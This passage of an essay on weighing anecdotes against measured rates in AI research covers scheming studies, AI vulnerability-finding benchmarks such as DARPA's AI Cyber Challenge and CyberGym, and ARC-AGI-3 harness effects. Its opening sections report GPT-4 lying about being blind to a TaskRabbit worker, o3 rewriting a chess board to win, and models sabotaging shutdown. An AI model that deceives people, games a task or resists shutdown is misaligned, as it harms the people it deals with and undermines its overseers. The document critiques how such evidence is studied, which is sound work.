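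Sceptics can test the duller explanation as strictly as the exciting one. Pfungst predicted that the horse Hans would fail when the questioner didn't know the answer, so correct answers in that test would have counted against his explanation.

### The same criticism of AI research

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, retell the history of ape language research because they see similar weaknesses in research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have. They cite a widely repeated story about OpenAI's GPT-4. The model pretended to be blind when it tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. The full prompts are not public, so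 outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

They also criticize a study of models that cheated at chess, because its definition of a hack included unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the opponent but might simply have been bad. They accept the study's conclusion about o3 because it tried to rewrite the board, which is unmistakably a hack, in 74% of its games. A few suggestive examples would not have persuaded them.

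Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the criticism to other research that describes AI failures in human terms. One team reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which suggested a drive for self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to incentives for finishing the task.

Gupta and colleagues also show that a percentage can be unreliable. They had language models judge which answers in a single set of AI-generated answers were misaligned, meaning at odds with what people want. The rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged and whether borderline scores counted. A reported rate therefore means little unless readers know how successes were counted.

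Some researchers reply that anecdotes are reasonable evidence when the concern is the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would show that the player is cheating. This is a good answer if the dispute is about whether the player cheats, but it is less convincing if somebody has promised that the player never makes a wrong call, because one bad call disproves that promise whatever caused it.

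### Possibility, rate and cause

A single verified case can prove that something is possible. When Mythos produced an input that crashed OpenBSD, the crash proved that the flaw existed and that a system with this set-up could find it, even if many other runs had failed. One case can also refute a general claim. If an AI system found one clear example of a new kind of software flaw, that would disprove the claim that AI systems can find only familiar kinds, even if hundreds of their earlier finds had been familiar.

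Rare events also matter when many people use a system. If a model does something harmful once in a million uses and gets a billion uses a week, we should expect about 1,000 cases a week. An attacker needs to find a software flaw only once, because they can reuse a working exploit. A success rate of one in 10,000 may therefore alarm someone defending a computer network, even though it would be a poor score on a test.

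Estimating how often an AI system succeeds requires a count of all its runs under stated conditions. The flaw Mythos found in OpenBSD isn't enough for a company to estimate how often Mythos would find a serious flaw in the company's own software, which may be better or worse tested. The company would need results from many programs similar to its own.

To find out why a system succeeds, researchers have to change one thing at a time. FunSearch's developers did this with its components, and Pfungst did it with the horse Clever Hans by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Without such a comparison, even a 100% success rate could come from a system that relies on a copyright tag in the images.

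An anecdote can show that something is possible, but people often use it to draw conclusions about how often it happens or what caused it. For example, it is well supported that an AI found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years. Restating this as "AI can find what people miss" suggests that such discoveries are common and that the model's ability explains them.

### How the collections were made

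Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They chose stories from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and made the contributors of those stories co-authors. They describe the collection as fact-checked, and many of the stories come from the people who ran the experiments, so it is good evidence that the events it describes happened.

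However, Lehman and colleagues also write that the variety of stories highlights "how common and widespread" such surprises are. The stories come from more than 50 researchers working on very different problems, which supports the claim that surprises are widespread. But the stories can't show how common surprises are, because nobody knows how many experiments the people on those mailing lists had run without one. Ninety submissions would be a lot from 1,000 experiments but few from a million.

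Before the call went out, selection had also worked in the opposite direction, because researchers tended to treat a surprise as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave the episode out of their papers. Anyone reading only the published literature would have underestimated how often digital evolution surprised people. The collection put such episodes on record but did not measure how many had been left out.

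Krakovna compiled *Specification gaming examples in AI* by merging several earlier lists, and invited readers to submit missing cases through a form. She wanted the list to be comprehensive, which makes it useful for learning what kinds of loophole to guard against. It can't show whether gaming is becoming more frequent, because the number of entries also depends on how many people know about the list and submit cases.

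Companies choose which results to publicize, and they have a commercial reason to pick impressive ones. The better announcements also report failures. Anthropic disclosed how many runs its OpenBSD search took, Google DeepMind reported how few FunSearch runs reached the record cap set, and Feng and colleagues reported how many of their agent's answers to Erdős problems were wrong. Readers can calculate a success rate from such figures, but the company still chose which projects to publish.

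### The false reports that reached curl

Success stories about AI finding software flaws leave out many failures, some of which reached the developers of curl. The project ran a *bug bounty*, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. Many people began to submit plausible AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that every one of these reports occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each. The team had received eight in the previous week, which works out at 12 to 96 hours of work in total. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

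Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them did little because they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat. In January 2026, curl ended the bounty.

Yet Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, as *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes. Someone could conclude that AI was excellent at finding flaws by reading only those reports, or that it was useless by reading only the false ones. Neither set gives the success rate of any particular model, because the reporters used different tools and many never checked whether the flaw was real.

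An anecdote about failure can go out of date as quickly as a benchmark score. The false reports to curl have almost stopped since spring 2026, and the project's main difficulty is now the large number of good ones.

### Planted flaws in real programs

A competition can be as realistic as a real-world discovery and also provide a known total to measure results against. DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that spent about 143 hours searching real open-source programs for flaws without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in the programs, so they could tell which of these the systems had missed. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones, so that a language model could not simply reproduce answers from its training data.

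DARPA (2024) reports the semifinal results, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the final results. The figures combine all the teams' results.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found along the way | 1 | 18 |

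Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 real flaws that the systems had found in the final, 12 of which they had patched. If the systems had found real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, the programs would have contained only about 29 real flaws. There were probably many more, because real flaws, unlike planted ones, have usually survived years of testing.

Even a count of planted flaws can be wrong. DARPA first announced that there were 70, which put the detection rate at 77%, and later corrected the number to 63. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a 77% figure to a single AI agent. That figure may come from DARPA's first announcement, in which case it uses the uncorrected total and combines the finds of seven systems.

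Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary fuzzing, an older technique that uses no language model, on the competition's programs. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The AI systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. This is a better measure of what AI added than the headline figure of 86%, though for 15 of those 22 flaws the systems had been given a recent code change as a clue to the flaw's location.

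The final scores were a poor guide to ability. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to crashes and other breakdowns. Testing one program required about a terabyte of disk space, which probably caused two of the leading systems to fail. Another system ran out of memory and afterwards reported only the same flaw repeatedly. So observers can't assume that a flaw was too hard for a system that missed it.

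The average cost depends on what one counts. DARPA gave an average of about $152 per successful task, a category that included demonstrating a flaw, patching it, assessing a report and linking related results. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, which is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. That figure is much higher than $152, but it overstates the cost of finding a flaw because the money also paid for patches and for seven teams to search the same code.

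### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (2025) tests systems on a much larger set of real flaws, 1,507 from 188 software projects. The system receives the program's code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The best systems in 2025 succeeded about 20% of the time, a figure too old to describe today's models. The researchers also discovered 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete earlier repairs.

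CyberGym's large number of tasks makes its success rate more precise. If the tasks were independent, a score of 20% on 1,507 of them would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for a score of 86% on DARPA's 63 planted flaws. But people had already discovered CyberGym's flaws, so a model may have read about them in training, which is less likely for the flaws DARPA's organizers wrote. CyberGym's main test also gives the system a description of what to look for, so it measures how well the system can reproduce a flaw rather than whether it can discover one.

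Researchers still use the benchmark. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends it to cover finding a flaw and repairing it. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares models on all 1,507 tasks. It ran the open models in one common harness but took the closed commercial models' scores from their developers, so a difference between the two groups may partly reflect the harness.

### What to report with a surprising find

A developer can make an anecdote much more informative by publishing a few facts with it:

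- **Attempts.** The report should give the number of runs, including trial runs and runs on other targets that led nowhere. It is best to fix the target and the number of runs in advance.
- **Failures.** It should describe how the other runs ended, how many false alarms they produced and how long people spent checking them.
- **Human help.** It should say who chose the problem, what hints the prompt contained and whether anyone stepped in during the run. In the TaskRabbit story, these facts changed the meaning of the result.
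- **Earlier work.** It should say who searched for a previous solution, where they looked and what they found.
- **A comparison.** It should give the results of an older model, a conventional tool or random search on the same task with the same budget.

The comparison needs enough runs to rule out chance. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in 3 of 1,000 runs and an older model in none of 1,000. Two equally good models could produce this result by chance. If each had a true success rate of 0.2%, each would have about a 14% chance of no successes and a 32% chance of three or more. If the new model instead succeeded in 30 of 10,000 runs and the older one in none of 10,000, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

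## Whether puzzle scores and real-world discoveries agree

Controlled tests include the failures that anecdotes leave out, so they help check the impression that striking discoveries give. In the first half of 2026, the two kinds of evidence seemed to disagree. AI systems were finding decades-old software flaws and settling mathematical conjectures, but leading models could hardly play ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that come without instructions and that untrained people can work out. By the end of the year the best models had caught up, although their scores still depended heavily on the harness.

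ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, now reports results from two harnesses. The *standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The *provider adapter* also uses memory features that the model's developer built for it. Most of the scores below are for hidden games and come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal's account of the annual results that the foundation released on 4 December.

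| 2026 | Discovery | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | – | Leading models: under 1% | – |
| April and May | Anthropic announces the zero-days found by Claude Mythos Preview; an internal OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | GPT-5.5: 0.43%; Claude Opus 4.7: 0.18% | – |
| July | OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8%; Claude Opus 5: 30.2% | – |
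| September | OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% |
| November and December | A non-public Anthropic model proves the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture; Levent Alpöge proves the Riemann hypothesis with Claude | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%; Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100%; Claude Fable 5.2: 97.7% |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have both a discovery and a score in the table. The low spring scores come from different models than the discoveries listed beside them, so they don't show that Mythos Preview would have failed at the games. The comparison is uneven even for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the proof came from a version called Sol Ultra that ran 64 subagents in parallel, while the 7.8% score came from a harness without tools.

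A model's scores can also differ widely between puzzle tests. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier set of grid puzzles. Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, those puzzles come with worked examples.

### What went wrong in the early games

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, uses 160 replays of public games to explain why the two models failed. The foundation wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding assistants compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

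Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a container the right way and use it to paint a copy of a target. Claude Opus 4.7 knew by the fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by the sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never connected the two observations, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, the symbol-matching game, as Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

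Sometimes a model completed a level without learning how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, acting as if a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and pursue it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without committing to it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 recognized that movements were mirrored, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. But the foundation studied GPT-5.5 in a separate set-up that encouraged it to explain itself, because it had not returned its reasoning in the ordinary test.

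By July the main difficulty had shifted to planning. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.6 Sol usually understood how a game worked but lost later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a long plan (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*).

### OpenAI's objection to the harness

OpenAI blamed much of Sol's low score on the standard harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its models reason privately before each move, and the harness discarded that reasoning afterward. Suppose Sol worked out that a switch opened a door and decided to fetch a key before going through. On the next move, it would see that it had pressed the switch, along with a brief note, but it would no longer have its plan.

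The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 40 screens. In a long game, Sol lost its early observations as well as its reasoning.

OpenAI changed two settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When a conversation grows too long, *compaction* replaces it with a summary of the main points. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

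OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%, far below the 100% in ARC Prize's slogan, which isn't an average. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, accompanies 342 replays of people playing the public games, so outsiders can check such estimates.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's score of 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. These scores don't support the claim, because Sol's is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the hidden ones. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the hidden ones.

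Chollet replied that developers may not use a harness made for the test or one that contains knowledge of its format, but may use general settings available to every customer. He admitted that this could make comparisons between companies less even, but thought it tolerable if testers reported the settings and the cost. His distinction is reasonable, because OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and neither tells the model anything about the games.

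Other harnesses gave the models more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against earlier moves and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99%. When a game went badly, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, which raises the average somewhat. NVIDIA (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to an agent system that the company had first used to speed up software for graphics chips. This system completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%.

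These results show that the summer's models could play the games if someone gave them a good method. But ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure, in large part, whether a model can turn observations into rules and test them, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed at that. A designer who builds the method into the harness has solved part of the problem for the model.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games in both harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

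| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098, presumably because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same game.

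In the standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. One possibility is that a model that does no private reasoning loses less of its thinking between moves and puts more of it into the notes it can keep.

The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%, both in the standard harness. The widely made comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% used runs in different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But her title overstates the harness's effect. Changing the model from Sol to Astra in the standard harness added about 55 percentage points, while switching Astra from the standard harness to the adapter added about 37. When Sol also used retained reasoning and compaction, it reached only 38.3% on the public games.

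Newer models' scores still depend on the harness. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% with the adapter, but it scored 70.3% in the standard harness, below Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand that it made up as it played. In a game with bars that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes to the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10, in the order it meant to make them. Another note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise.

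Such notes address the most common failure in the May replays because they connect what an action does with a rule and a plan. In a separate run, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and the guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, which represents a typical successful player, on 96% of levels. It averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level, which would mean about 19 actions on a level with a baseline of 40.

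Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. This surprised the foundation, which had expected that even an AI that could win would need to explore much more than a person.

The comparison favours Astra in some ways. It could reason without a time limit between moves and write notes, while the human testers had no scratch pad. ARC Prize paid the testers $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish quickly but none to save actions. Astra's best run also cost about $340 per game, whereas a tester cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. But Astra didn't win by trying random moves until something worked, which was mostly how the best entry in the preview competition had won.

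### Three explanations of the earlier gap

Models that could make discoveries may have done so badly at the games because the two tasks need different abilities, because the harness hid an ability the models already had, or because discoveries depend on knowledge that the games exclude. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they lead to different predictions.

If proofs and unfamiliar games need different abilities, a model could become very good at proofs and remain poor at the games, even with a good memory. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to fit this pattern in July. GPT-6 Astra fits it less well because it scores highly on both mathematics and games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, as well as the near-perfect score on the games. Faisal reports that ARC Prize now sees the same abilities in the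 games and in the recent AI proofs, namely working out what to aim for, planning, remembering and exploring.

That description is plausible, but the foundation offered it after the fact. OpenAI may have improved the two skills separately, for example by training Astra on both proofs and many games of a similar style. One model doing well at both doesn't show that they depend on the same ability.

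Sol's poor result is best explained by both a poor harness and a real weakness in planning. Its score on the public games nearly tripled once it could remember its reasoning, which suggests that the standard harness had hidden some of its ability. But Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the standard harness, under the same memory handicap, so lost memory was probably not Sol's only problem.

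The standard harness tests whether a model can solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to do this, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill. But results with the adapter are more relevant for predicting how a model will perform at work, because the products people use also preserve the model's reasoning.

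The explanation based on knowledge is that leading models can reason well only in areas their training has covered, as Chollet and colleagues argued in January. Mythos knew about many earlier bugs, and the cycle double cover proof began with published results, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* avoids language and specialist knowledge. On this account, models should do well in fields with a large literature and badly at the games, where their knowledge may even mislead them, as it did when GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout.

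Astra's score is strong evidence against the idea that models need such knowledge, unless its training included so many similar games that the hidden ones were familiar, which outsiders can't check. Knowledge probably still helps with discoveries. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's score on a test of exploiting software flaws fell from 100% to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, though some of the drop may be because the replacement flaws were harder.

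### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but doesn't consider it an artificial general intelligence, and it lists several things that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. The game mechanics are *deterministic*, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can learn a rule from one or two observations. Outside a game, a method may work 70% of the time, and it can take several dozen tries to be reasonably sure it does better than one that works half the time.

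Each game also has a fixed goal, which the player has to discover. The game displays the current level, so a player who reaches the goal knows at once. This makes the level number a kind of verifier. By contrast, a mathematician may work on a promising conjecture for years without learning whether it is true, and someone looking for a flaw in code that has none never gets a signal to stop.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed by Astra's symbolic models of the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects the model to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. The discoveries of 2026 are consistent with his view, because many of them also came from tasks with a crash detector or a proof checker. High game scores and real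 discoveries may therefore agree only where a system can find out whether it has succeeded.

The games also can't show whether a system can invent something, because their designers already know a solution. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal says it will contain tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones.

### A test that would join the two records

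Researchers could learn more by giving the same models both puzzles and real-world discovery tasks under the same conditions. They might commission secret software unlike any existing program, with its own programming language and network protocol. A model would have to learn how the software worked by using it, much as it does with a game. It would then look for flaws that the programmers had introduced by accident, so nobody would know the answers in advance.

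Security specialists who had never seen the software would take the same test as a human baseline. The models would also play new hidden games and search ordinary open-source programs. Each task would have one budget, and the models would attempt it with both a standard harness and one that preserved their reasoning.

If the tasks need different abilities, a model's score on the games would be only weakly related to how many flaws it found in the invented software. If poor harnesses hide ability, preserving the models' reasoning should improve their results on all three tasks. If discovery depends mainly on knowledge, models should do well on the open-source programs but fall behind the specialists on the invented software.

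The researchers would have to include weaker models, because the best ones all score close to 100% on the current games. ARC Prize's list has a useful range, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35% and Grok 4.7 at 10%. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so game scores and discoveries could correlate for that reason alone. The researchers should also check whether the games predict discoveries better than an ordinary programming test does.
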